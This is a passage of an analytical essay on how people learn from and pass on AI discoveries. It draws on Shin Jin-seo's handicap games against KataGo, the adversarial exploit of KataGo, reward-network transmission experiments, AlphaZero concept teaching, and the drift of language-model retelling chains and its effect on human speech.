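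In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark ten years since Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*, Shin had five hours per game and one 30-second overtime period. KataGo, running on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, had no overall limit but had to make each move within 20 seconds. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

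The most important condition was the handicap. He began each game with two black stones on the board, an advantage of 18.5 points, and the estimated chance of winning at the start was 99% in his favour. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* gives the results:

| Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin Jin-seo resigned |
| 19 July | 290 | Shin Jin-seo won by 4.5 points |
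| 21 July | 221 | Shin Jin-seo won by 11.5 points |

Many experts had said beforehand that a single win would be a success. The 20-second limit hardly handicapped the program further, since in his view it gave KataGo enough time to find its best move every time. However, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as saying he could not claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones. Three games is a very small sample, since a player with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two about 22% of the time.

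The second game showed how useful copying can be. It opened with one of the long joseki that players have adopted since AlphaGo. One wrong move in these sequences can ruin a position, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that Shin Jin-seo followed the joseki for more than 50 moves without an error. By then a quarter of the board was settled, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

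In the third game he left the line he knew on his first move, after thinking for 2 minutes and 25 seconds. He had found in practice that the usual reply led to similar games with good chances, but he wanted a new path, one he said KataGo probably knew and he did not. After that he avoided large fights and protected his lead. He had noticed that KataGo takes no desperate risks even when it is behind, which suits a defensive opponent with an 18-point start.

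In April 2026, Asia Today reported him as saying that he used to be a fighting player and had tried to become more like AI, which plays only to win. He said players were right to imitate AI but should not give up their own style to do so. *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (류, 2026) reports that after the third game in July, he said he had given up his style completely and played defensively just to win, which he found very hard. The two statements are compatible because in July he changed his style to exploit KataGo's habits, not to resemble it.

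He gave his fullest answer in the August interview with Seoul Shinmun, where he said that top players have memorised most of the "blue spots", the points that Go software marks as best. He said that nobody can copy everything, so success goes to the player who best turns this material into something of his own. He thought that anyone who believes the best imitator simply wins has not thought deeply about Go. In July he had also said that nobody can memorise every move from the middle game onwards. This is one player's account of his own success, but the second game fits it. He had memorised the opening, but in the middle game he chose to cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two and won the fight that followed.

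### What the strongest player could not teach

A much weaker player had beaten KataGo three years earlier without any handicap. In February 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it without computer help during play. He had learned his strategy from another program.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave, Pelrine and colleagues describe that program in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained it only to beat KataGo, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

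The program had found a weakness in KataGo. It let KataGo's stones form a ring around one of its own small groups, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not respond until it was too late, and the program captured the whole ring. A competent human player would have seen the threat. Pelrine studied the program's games, learned the strategy and used it himself. The strategy also worked against other leading programs.

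The usual advice to copy the most successful individual would have failed here. KataGo had a far better record than Pelrine or the program he learned from, but somebody who studied only KataGo's games would not have found the trick. Feedback from wins and losses corrects only the mistakes that opponents exploit, and KataGo's opponents in self-play mostly had the same blind spot, so they rarely exploited it. The trick came from a weak player that differed from KataGo, and somebody ranking players by strength would have ignored that player.

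The trick is of little use against people, who anticipate it, so it cannot replace what professionals learned from KataGo. But it qualifies Shin Jin-seo's claim that no human could beat AI in an even game, at least for the programs of early 2023. Both men did well by studying how the program behaved, including where it was predictable, and both had to do something it would not have done.

### Did AI cause the improvement?

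The AI programs became available to everyone at about the same time, so no comparable group of professionals kept to the old methods. Choi, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no explicit comparison group and rely on how stable the patterns had been before. That reasoning is fairly persuasive for joseki. Other software and other dominant players had come and gone during those 15 years without much effect on concentration, but when the AI programs arrived, the leading patterns changed almost at once to ones that the programs rated as better balanced.

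The argument about better decisions is similar but has some extra support. Shin and colleagues allowed for differences between individuals, so a change in who was playing cannot easily explain the rise. The gains were also largest among young players and in the opening, where one would expect study with a program to help most. Better information on how much each professional used AI, and from what date, would make the argument much stronger.

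A more serious difficulty is that KataGo scored the moves, and professionals had been studying with KataGo or similar programs. Their scores may have improved partly because they learned the program's preferences. KataGo also estimates the chance of winning as if both players would go on to play almost as well as a program, so a simple move that a person can handle may get a lower score than a brilliant one that a person would probably fail to follow up correctly.

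In the third game of the 2026 series, for example, Shin Jin-seo accepted a small loss in the upper right corner to keep the position simple. The commentator Park Jung-sang praised this choice in Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, saying that Shin took the loss on purpose. The Decision Quality Index would penalize the move, even though the move probably made a human win more likely.

This bias is unlikely to explain everything. KataGo is so much stronger than any professional that its evaluations must carry a lot of information about good play, and Choi, Kim and colleagues report that players who made better moves by the program's measure also won more often. This shows that the scores are meaningful, but it doesn't show that the profession as a whole improved, because those wins came against other people and the total number of wins would stay the same if every player became equally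 stronger.

A fixed opponent would be a better test. Park said after the series that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been a difficult handicap for a human player. That may be right, but no professional played KataGo in 2015, so there is no earlier result to compare with. Shin Jin-seo's practice results are not much better evidence. Three days before the first game, he said he had never won with two stones before he received the invitation, but had won more often once he began to prepare. In August he said he had never won with two stones even during his preparation, though he had been playing against weaker settings.

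Professionals may have memorised good moves without understanding Go any better. In the first of several tests of this possibility, Shin and colleagues removed every decision that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The quality of the remaining 60% still rose after AI arrived. They describe the increase as "similar" but give no percentage. Players therefore did not improve only by repeating KataGo's first choices, though they may have copied its second choices or the first choices of a different program.

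They also found that decisions between moves 21 and 50 improved, although by move 21, 99% of games in their archive had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. They argue that players could not have memorised the best move for positions that had never occurred. But joseki are corner sequences, and a player can repeat a memorised one when the rest of the board is new. Shin Jin-seo's 50-move sequence in the second game also suggests that professionals can memorise moves well past move 20.

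Play also improved immediately after an opponent had departed from the program's best line, which is harder to explain by memorisation because a memorised sequence of best moves would no longer apply. Players do prepare replies to common mistakes, so some of this improvement could still be memory, but they cannot prepare for every mistake. In the last test, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AIs to their archive and dated them just before superhuman AI arrived, so that human moves copied from those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. However, 600,000 moves is only about 10,000 games at 60 moves each, a small sample of what professionals could have seen in private study.

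The studies make it very likely that AI changed how professionals open the game and likely that it made them better players, though the measured gain is probably somewhat too large because it was judged using a program from the same family. It remains uncertain how much of the gain is understanding. Researchers could learn more by comparing professionals who trained heavily with AI and those who did not, using positions that programs misjudge or unusual board sizes for which nobody has memorised a joseki.

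## Controlled tests of whether people learn and pass on machine discoveries

The studies of professional Go had no comparison group, but researchers can create one in a laboratory. They can add a machine to some groups but not others, later remove it, and see whether people still use what it found.

### A route that people copied and then lost

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) asked 177 people to plan routes through small networks. On its project page, *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development calls this the first controlled experiment to show people learning socially from an AI.

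Each network had six nodes, with two arrows leading out of each. Following an arrow either earned 140 or 20 points or lost 20 or 100. Participants could see the whole network and had 15 seconds to enter a route of eight moves.

People tend to go wrong on such tasks in a predictable way: they stop thinking about a route once it includes a large loss. The researchers describe how attractive a move looks with this formula:

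value of a move = its own points + (1 − γ) × value of the best next move

Here γ is the share of future points that the planner disregards at that step. In a pilot study, the researchers estimated γ at 0.45 after a loss of 100 and 0.20 after any other move. Suppose one route loses 100 points and then earns 140 twice, while another earns 20 three times. The first is worth 180 points and the second 60. But a planner with the pilot study's values of γ would value the first at −100 + 0.55 × (140 + 0.8 × 140) = 38.6 points and the second at 20 + 0.8 × (20 + 0.8 × 20) = 48.8, and so would tend to choose the worse route.

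The researchers set their algorithm the opposite way, with γ at 0.05 after a large loss and 0.50 otherwise. With these settings, the same two routes are worth 99.5 and 35 points. They tuned the algorithm to score about as well as a person in the pilot study because they did not want a superhuman player. The algorithm differed from people mainly in what it missed.

The experiment used transmission chains of eight players, all given the same network. Each player watched an animation of the previous player's route, saw its score and then entered their own. For each of 800 networks, one chain consisted only of people, and in another the algorithm was the second player. The algorithm played its own route if that scored at least as well as the previous player's, and otherwise copied the previous player's route. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were watching a person or a program.

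In half of the networks, the habit of avoiding large losses lowered players' scores. There, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected from the human-only chains. The next person's advantage was about 13 points, which was not clearly different from zero, and from the fifth player on there was none. In human-only chains, scores rose by about 4 points from one player to the next. The researchers had predicted that the algorithm's contribution would last, but it was worth about eight steps of ordinary improvement and disappeared within three.

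The main reason seems to be that people disliked the look of the algorithm's routes. Participants copied high-scoring routes more than low-scoring ones, but at equal scores they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a person. This can't have been prejudice against machines, since participants did not know whether they were watching a person or the algorithm. In the human-only chains, too, participants copied a route slightly less if it contained more large losses. The algorithm, second in the chain, countered this bias only once, while the bias affected copying at every later handover.

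The design also made some loss inevitable. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that any single influence eventually disappears from such a chain if each copy has some chance of failing. The human bias only sped this up. In their simulation, the benefit could last if algorithms kept appearing at random places in the chain, which is closer to how a Go professional consults a program every day. Participants also saw only one earlier route, once, with no other demonstrator's route to compare it with.

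### A strategy that outlasted the machines

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,155 people for a larger experiment that gave learners that choice and much more practice. They reported it in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026, according to the science news service idw.

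The networks now had 12 points and 30 links, and participants made ten moves. Each link added 400, 200, 100 or 0 to the score or subtracted 50. Participants could see only the links leading out of points they had already reached. Each point had a hidden level from 0 to 3. The best links on level 0 added 200. Links worth 400 existed only on level 3, and every path there from level 0 included at least three losses.

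A small invented network shows why the losses pay. Points A and B are on level 0, and moving between them earns 200 in either direction. From A, a player can also move to C, from C to D and from D to E, losing 50 each time. E and F are on level 3, and moving between them earns 400 in either direction. A player who starts at A sees one link worth 200 and another that costs 50. The running totals for the two strategies are:

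| Moves made | Back and forth between A and B | A to C, D and E, then between E and F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | −50 |
| 3 | 600 | −150 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| 7 | 1,400 | 1,450 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,650 |

The better strategy trails in points until the seventh move. A player who accepts one loss faces another, and has no reason to expect anything better after the third. One participant wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

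The machine player was a small neural network that also saw only the next links. It learned by Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates what each move earns immediately plus what the best play afterwards will earn. It started with random moves, so it sometimes took a 400-point link by chance. In the invented network, its estimate for the move from E to F would rise first, then its estimate for D to E, because that move leads to E, and then those for C to D and A to C. The program first settled on the greedy strategy and found the better one later. It practised on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while people in the first generation managed six networks.

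The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, every player was a person. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all players in later generations were people.

From the second generation on, participants tried two networks alone, then saw the average scores of five randomly chosen players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. On each of four networks, they watched that player's route, repeated it move by move, tried the network themselves and compared the results. Finally, they solved four new networks alone, as demonstrations for the next generation. Because nobody met the same network twice, participants had to work out a rule that applied to new networks instead of memorising routes.

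None of the 195 people in the first generations discovered the strategy of accepting losses. In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 discovered it, in the fourth generation, and four others learned it from that person. Nine of the 15 mixed populations kept the strategy to the end. The other six had it in the generation right after the machines but lost it later.

In that first generation of learners, 90% chose a machine to copy, compared with the 37.5% expected from random choice. The screen showed only scores, although participants knew that some players might be machines. About 2% of learners would have had no machine among their five options, so nearly everyone who could copy a machine did.

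Many also understood what they had copied. Participants wrote down their strategy before and after learning from a demonstrator. In the later generations of the mixed populations, the share who mentioned deliberately accepting losses rose from 2.7% before learning to 39.8% after. In the human-only populations, it was 1.9% after learning. The next generation never saw these notes, so each generation had to work out the rule again from the moves.

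The researchers counted a population as having kept the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so one person in eight was enough. They also report that by the last generation, every participant in the mixed populations was linked to a machine through a line of demonstrators. This was true even in populations that had lost the strategy, so such a link does not show that a participant had learned it.

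The advantage was also shrinking. The researchers estimated that participants in mixed populations led by about 405 points per network in the first generation of learners and by 229 in the last. Their average fell from about 1,890 to 1,815, while the human-only average rose from about 1,480 to 1,590. Five generations are too few to tell whether the lead would have leveled off or disappeared.

### How much the researchers had to adjust

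The strategy may have lasted because people could choose whom to copy, but the two experiments differed in many other ways. The 2025 experiment had three machines instead of one, the machines had a much larger advantage over people, and learners got practice with feedback. Its participants also had to learn a rule that fits into a sentence, whereas the 2022 participants copied a particular route.

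Brinkmann and colleagues needed ten rounds of pilot studies to find a suitable task. In the first round, participants saw the whole network but did not find the strategy, and could not repeat it even after watching it. In the second, only 4 of 10 participants could reproduce the strategy after the researchers explained it in writing. A simpler version was too easy, because some participants found the strategy without help. The researchers then hid the unexplored links so people could no longer reason backwards from the large rewards.

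The researchers also simplified the strategy. Participants had struggled to learn an exact number of losses, so the final version only required them to take a loss whenever one was available. The researchers also removed the roughly 9% of networks in which greedy play did better, because these confused learners. In the last pilot, 9 of 20 people copied the strategy without error.

The experiment therefore shows convincingly that people can preserve a discovery they would almost never make themselves. But the result of 9 out of 15 can't be used to estimate how often this happens elsewhere, because the researchers adjusted the task until it could happen.

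### Three conditions and a simulation

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can lastingly change a culture if it meets three conditions. It must be hard for people to discover, or they would already have it. People must be able to learn it and pass it on. It must also be visibly better than the alternatives, so that learners choose it. These conditions match the three processes of cultural evolution, with the machine supplying variation and people handling transmission and selection.

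The researchers explored the conditions in a simulation with the same structure of five generations of eight agents. Each agent played randomly, greedily or optimally, scoring on average 600, 1,400 and 2,200 respectively. The researchers varied how likely a person was to discover the optimal strategy and how reliably learners copied it. Machines were 1,000 times as likely as people to discover it.

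When learners copied the best of five possible demonstrators, adding three machines to the first generation let populations keep strategies that people alone would hardly ever have found. The machines added little if people could easily find the strategy themselves, and the strategy was lost again if copying failed too often. When learners copied a demonstrator at random, the machines had almost no effect, even though the machines had made the same discovery.

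A simplified calculation shows why choosing whom to copy matters so much. Suppose 3 players in 8 know the strategy and 70% of attempts to copy it succeed. A learner who copies at random has a 3/8 chance of picking someone who knows it, so about 26% of the next generation will know it, followed by 18%, 13% and 9% in later generations. A learner who sees the scores of five players will find at least one who knows it about 98% of the time. About 69% of the next generation will then know it, and the share will stay near 70% because almost every learner can still find someone who knows the strategy.

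The calculation may also explain why six of the mixed populations lost the strategy despite choosing well. Roughly 40% of learners could state the strategy in words. If only that share succeed, about one generation in ten will by chance have at most one successful learner out of eight. The paper predicts that larger populations are less likely to lose the strategy, as in Henrich's model.

### When success is hard to see

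In the experiment, learners saw each demonstrator's average score, which measured exactly what the researchers paid for. The simulation made success even easier to see. According to the paper, random variation in scores had a standard deviation of about 14 points, while the strategies were 800 points apart. The simulation therefore compared learners who could hardly be mistaken about who was best with learners who ignored success, while most real choices fall somewhere between these two cases.

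Suppose a doctor has to choose between two colleagues' treatments after seeing ten patients receive each. One treatment works for 60% of patients and the other for 50%. The better treatment will have more successes about 59% of the time, the same number 16% of the time, and fewer 25% of the time. A doctor who copies the treatment with more successes will therefore often choose the worse one by chance. Under these conditions, a machine's discovery with a modest advantage could spread slowly or disappear, even if it was easy to learn.

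Comparing strategies too early can mislead learners more than noise does. In the invented network, the greedy strategy would have 600 points after three moves and the better strategy −150, and the greedy strategy would still be ahead after six. Learners who copied whoever was doing best at that point would drop the better strategy more reliably than if they had chosen at random. Crop rotation and preventive medicine often pose the same problem because they require sacrifices first and bring benefits years later.

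People who can't judge success themselves have to use other rules for choosing whom to copy, such as prestige or the majority, or rely on somebody else's measurement. Unusually, Go professionals get a score from the same program that makes the discovery, and tournament results provide some check on that score. A score can also leave out something that matters. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that people may have avoided some strategies for good reasons, such as ethical objections, so a machine's discovery may be better only by the measure people are shown.

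### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The reward networks were new to everyone, so participants had no expertise to use or unlearn. By contrast, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that people did not have and tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world.

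The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that it corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its neural network produces a list of numbers, as many as 16,384 in one of the layers they studied. A direction is a list of weights, one for each of these numbers. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

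The researchers found the weights using AlphaZero's search, which explores many possible continuations before each move and selects one over others. They looked for weights that gave the selected line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step. Suppose the numbers are (3, 1, 2) on the selected line and (1, 1, 4) on a rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) work here because they give scores of 3 and 1. Of the weights that worked, the researchers chose those with the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero and keeps the concept simple. For concepts that involve avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the comparison.

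The researchers started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late in its training. Many of the candidate ideas were still useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first stage tested whether each concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained this "student" on some of the examples and tested it on others. Training on a useful concept should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

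The second filter tested for novelty, because *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown that the network contains many human chess concepts, although it never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. "Novel" here means poorly represented in a sample of human games as AlphaZero's network encodes them, so a player could have had the same idea without leaving a clear trace in that sample.

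One of the surviving concepts shows why such ideas are easy to miss. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could attack it, and then back to e3, which seems to waste a move. The detour draws the pawn to h6, which weakens the cover around Black's king. White can then later give up the queen (9 points by the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (6 points together) and still stand better. With the pawn on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

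Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. Only the first and last phases were scored, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

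| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would match a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the four players solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper reports a standard error of 0.12. But with two negative results among 13 whole-number changes, a standard error calculated across concepts could not be much below 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that.

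Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and four players are too few to show much more. The most important gap is that the grandmasters had no control group. The student network effectively had one, because the researchers also trained it on random positions and compared the results, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions between the two sets of puzzles. The players may therefore have learned something more general, such as that the answer was probably a quiet, odd-looking move. The researchers mention this possibility but think it less likely for players who look for such moves anyway. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random.

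The grandmasters also did not have to teach the concepts to anyone else, so the study offers no evidence that these ideas would survive being passed on, as the strategy did in nine of the reward-network populations. The concepts might be harder to pass on than the strategy. A participant in the reward-network experiment could have told a friend to accept losses until the large rewards appear, but the chess researchers tried to describe the concept behind the bishop move and admitted that their explanation might not capture it fully. A grandmaster would probably have to teach it through examples, as AlphaZero did, and the pupil might draw a different lesson from them.

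### A discovery that people use but do not learn

AlphaFold meets two of the three conditions and fails the other. It predicts protein structures far better than people can, and researchers can see this advantage by checking its predictions against laboratory measurements. But Brinkmann and colleagues write that its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions. They describe it as a discovery that people can neither learn nor preserve among themselves, which may leave them dependent on the machine.

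This is the researchers' judgement, not a measured result. Testing it would require something like the chess study. Biologists would predict how unfamiliar proteins fold, study AlphaFold's answers for similar ones, and then try again with new proteins. The test might show that they had learned more than they could explain.

Biologists can copy a structure predicted by AlphaFold into a database, a paper or a plan for a new drug, but they don't acquire the program's ability to predict new ones. If they lost access to AlphaFold and similar programs, they would keep the structures already on file but would have to determine new ones by older methods. By contrast, participants in the reward-network experiment could solve networks that no machine had shown them, three generations after the last person who had watched a machine.

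## Language models as retellers of human culture

AlphaZero gave grandmasters new chess ideas. Most people use language models for more ordinary tasks, such as summarising a report, polishing an email or explaining a recipe, in which the model passes on what people have already written, with some changes. Each change may be too small to notice, but changes may add up if the text goes through a model again, and may spread if readers pick up the model's habits.

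### How retelling magnifies a small bias

Suppose a model summarises a news story, another model summarises the summary, and so on. At each step, a frightening detail has a 95% chance of surviving and a reassuring one has a 90% chance. If the story began with 100 details of each kind, the first summary keeps about 95 frightening details and 90 reassuring ones, a slight imbalance. After 20 steps, about 36 frightening details and 12 reassuring ones remain, because the small bias in each summary compounds.

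The same thing happens among people. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which adults learned a small artificial language, each from the output of the previous learner. Each person had only a weak preference for regular patterns, but the unpredictable variation gradually disappeared from the language. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises a related mathematical result by Griffiths and Kalish. If every learner updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, a long chain converges on the assumptions that the learners brought with them, so its final output reflects those assumptions more than the original message.

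My example simplifies by assuming fixed survival rates. If the first retelling drops most of the disfavored content and later retellings repeat the rest, the bias is large from the start and barely grows.

### What ChatGPT kept from human stories

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the material from five earlier experiments with people. The model had to shorten a story and could omit information. It then received its own summary with the same instruction, usually for three steps in all. They ran five such chains per experiment and recorded which details survived.

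| Content that ChatGPT kept more often | Compared with | Difference in share kept (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Social information, such as an affair | Non-social information, such as the weather | 32 |
| Threats | Other negative or neutral statements | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange details in invented myths | Other details | 8 |

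In the threat experiment, for instance, ChatGPT was more likely to retain a warning that a running shoe could cause sprained ankles than a remark that it might smell. It also tended to interpret ambiguous events negatively. In one story, a man took an old woman's bag, which could mean he was helping her or stealing from her.

All five of ChatGPT's preferences ran in the same direction as those of the people in the original studies, but the researchers did not test whether they were as strong. Some details also differed. ChatGPT favoured gossip over other social information, while people had kept both equally well. In the human chains, details that contradicted gender stereotypes survived better than those that fit them at first and worse later, whereas ChatGPT favoured details that fit the stereotypes from the first summary onward.

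Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to the training text, which results from people choosing what to repeat. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* also takes the result as a sign that the biases seen in laboratories operate in real human culture. This is plausible, but the instruction may have contributed too, because the researchers did not try other wordings. The sample was also small compared with that of a similar human experiment reported in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, which had 1,080 people in 360 chains. More chains would have added little, because ChatGPT gave similar answers each time, but more stories would have helped.

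The experiment is good evidence that the model had these biases, but it does little to show that they build up over successive summaries, because most of the change came in the first one.

### Longer chains and a newer model

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 generations, using six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and 20 human-written texts. Depending on the task, the model had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran five chains for every combination of model, text and task, for a total of 1,800.

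Rude and disrespectful language disappeared quickly in every case. When the models only rephrased texts, the mix of positive and negative tone stayed roughly the same, but texts became more positive in the two freer tasks. On average, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter and GPT-4o-mini made them longer. Reading difficulty could change little in one retelling but dramatically over a chain of them.

Perez and colleagues describe this drift with a straight line that they fit to the scores at the start and end of the chains:

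final score = I + s × initial score

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process leads to a resting point at I / (1 − s), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s. For example, if tone runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.3 and s is 0.4, the attractor is at 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 moves to −0.02 after one chain and 0.29 after two. A cheerful text that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.62 and then 0.55. After two chains, the gap between the texts has shrunk from 1.6 points to 0.26.

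Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, which is not very surprising, since any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies. The strength of attraction is more informative: it was greatest when models continued a text and least when they rephrased it. It was also weaker in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5, and in the large version of Llama 3 than in the small one, which might suggest that better models distort less.

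If so, they still distort a good deal. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, February 2026) reported chains of 100 steps with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step the model received a message and had to pass the important parts on to the next AI agent. One test used a news article about library renovations that contained 26 facts and qualifications. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 survived, and the text had shrunk from 195 words to about 50. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, and the result of the council's vote survived in 30% of them. Hedges and quotations disappeared much faster, and half of them were gone within one to three steps. These early losses matter more in practice than what remains after 100 steps, because few real messages pass through that many models.

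Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude from the loss of hedges in the library article that retelling makes claims sound more certain, but in their next test, retelling also made some claims sound less certain. They wrote ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. Tentative texts became more confident, but overconfident ones became more tentative, and by a larger amount.

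Some emotions persisted through retelling much more than others. Of posts about leaving a job, 96% of the anxious ones and 94% of the angry ones still had the same main emotion after 100 retellings, compared with 4% of those expressing disgust. The researchers then asked the model to write the message for a human reader. After this step, only 27% of the anxious posts still read as anxious, and 55% read as hopeful.

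This doesn't necessarily contradict the negativity that Acerbi and Stubbersfield found in 2023. They counted which events a summary kept, while Ghafouri and Ferrara had a language model judge the tone, and a model can keep a threat while describing it calmly. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not rerun the five older experiments, so their results don't settle whether current models still favour threats and stereotypes. The more general finding, that repeated retelling pulls different texts towards a model's own defaults, has held up.

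Those defaults depend on the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examines a telephone-game study in which models had passed on rumours with high fidelity. The original prompt told them to be as accurate as possible. The researchers reran the chains without that line and concluded that the fidelity had come from the prompt.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also gave people either original texts or the final retellings from the chains. Readers found the retellings more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts from them. A reader who chooses sources by how trustworthy they sound would therefore tend to choose the version that contains less information.

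### From ChatGPT into conversation

A model's habits become part of human culture only if people adopt them. Writing is weak evidence of this, because an author can paste in a word she would never use herself. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore studied speech. They first had GPT models edit thousands of texts, including scientific abstracts, emails and student essays, and compared word frequencies before and after. Each word's score is a log-odds ratio:

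score = ln [ (p₁ / (1 − p₁)) / (p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ]

Here p₀ is how often the word appears in the original texts and p₁ is how often it appears in the edited ones. A word that rises from 1 text in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000 scores about 3.0. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early GPT models.

The latest version of the study covers English-language podcasts from 2017 to April 2026. The researchers kept 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours, in which at least two people talked and a trained classifier judged the speech to be unscripted. To estimate how common "delve" would have become without ChatGPT, they used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the mix's frequency tracked that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the mix implies that 100 of every 10,000 episodes would contain "delve" and 144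 do, the estimated effect is a 44% increase.

| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | After the later decline |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all topics | +9% | −35% |

The figure for science and technology has a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. The increase in the general sample was weak, and in sports podcasts the word became slightly rarer. These small changes are a reason not to assume that English speakers in general now talk like chatbots.

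Other words changed along with "delve". Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated after use of "delve" had fallen. Words that ChatGPT tends not to use did not show a corresponding decline.

### Separating the machine's effect from ordinary change

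Words also become more or less common without the influence of machines. In the same podcasts, "pandemic" and "vaccine" surged in 2020 and 2021, and "gpu" became more common as machine learning grew. Those changes followed events, but no event obviously explains the rise of "meticulous".

Yakura and colleagues also repeated their analysis with earlier, made-up release dates for ChatGPT. After the 28 dates that fell at least 18 months before the real release, the words ChatGPT favours most showed almost no change in trend. This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT merely amplified a fashion that was already under way. Removing the podcasts that used "delve" most made little difference, so a few podcasts cannot explain the rise.

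The comparison still cannot show whether a speaker picked up the word from ChatGPT directly, from an article that somebody else had polished with it, or from another podcaster. Use of the control words might also have changed in response to ChatGPT, although the researchers avoided close synonyms to reduce this risk.

To test direct learning, they had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

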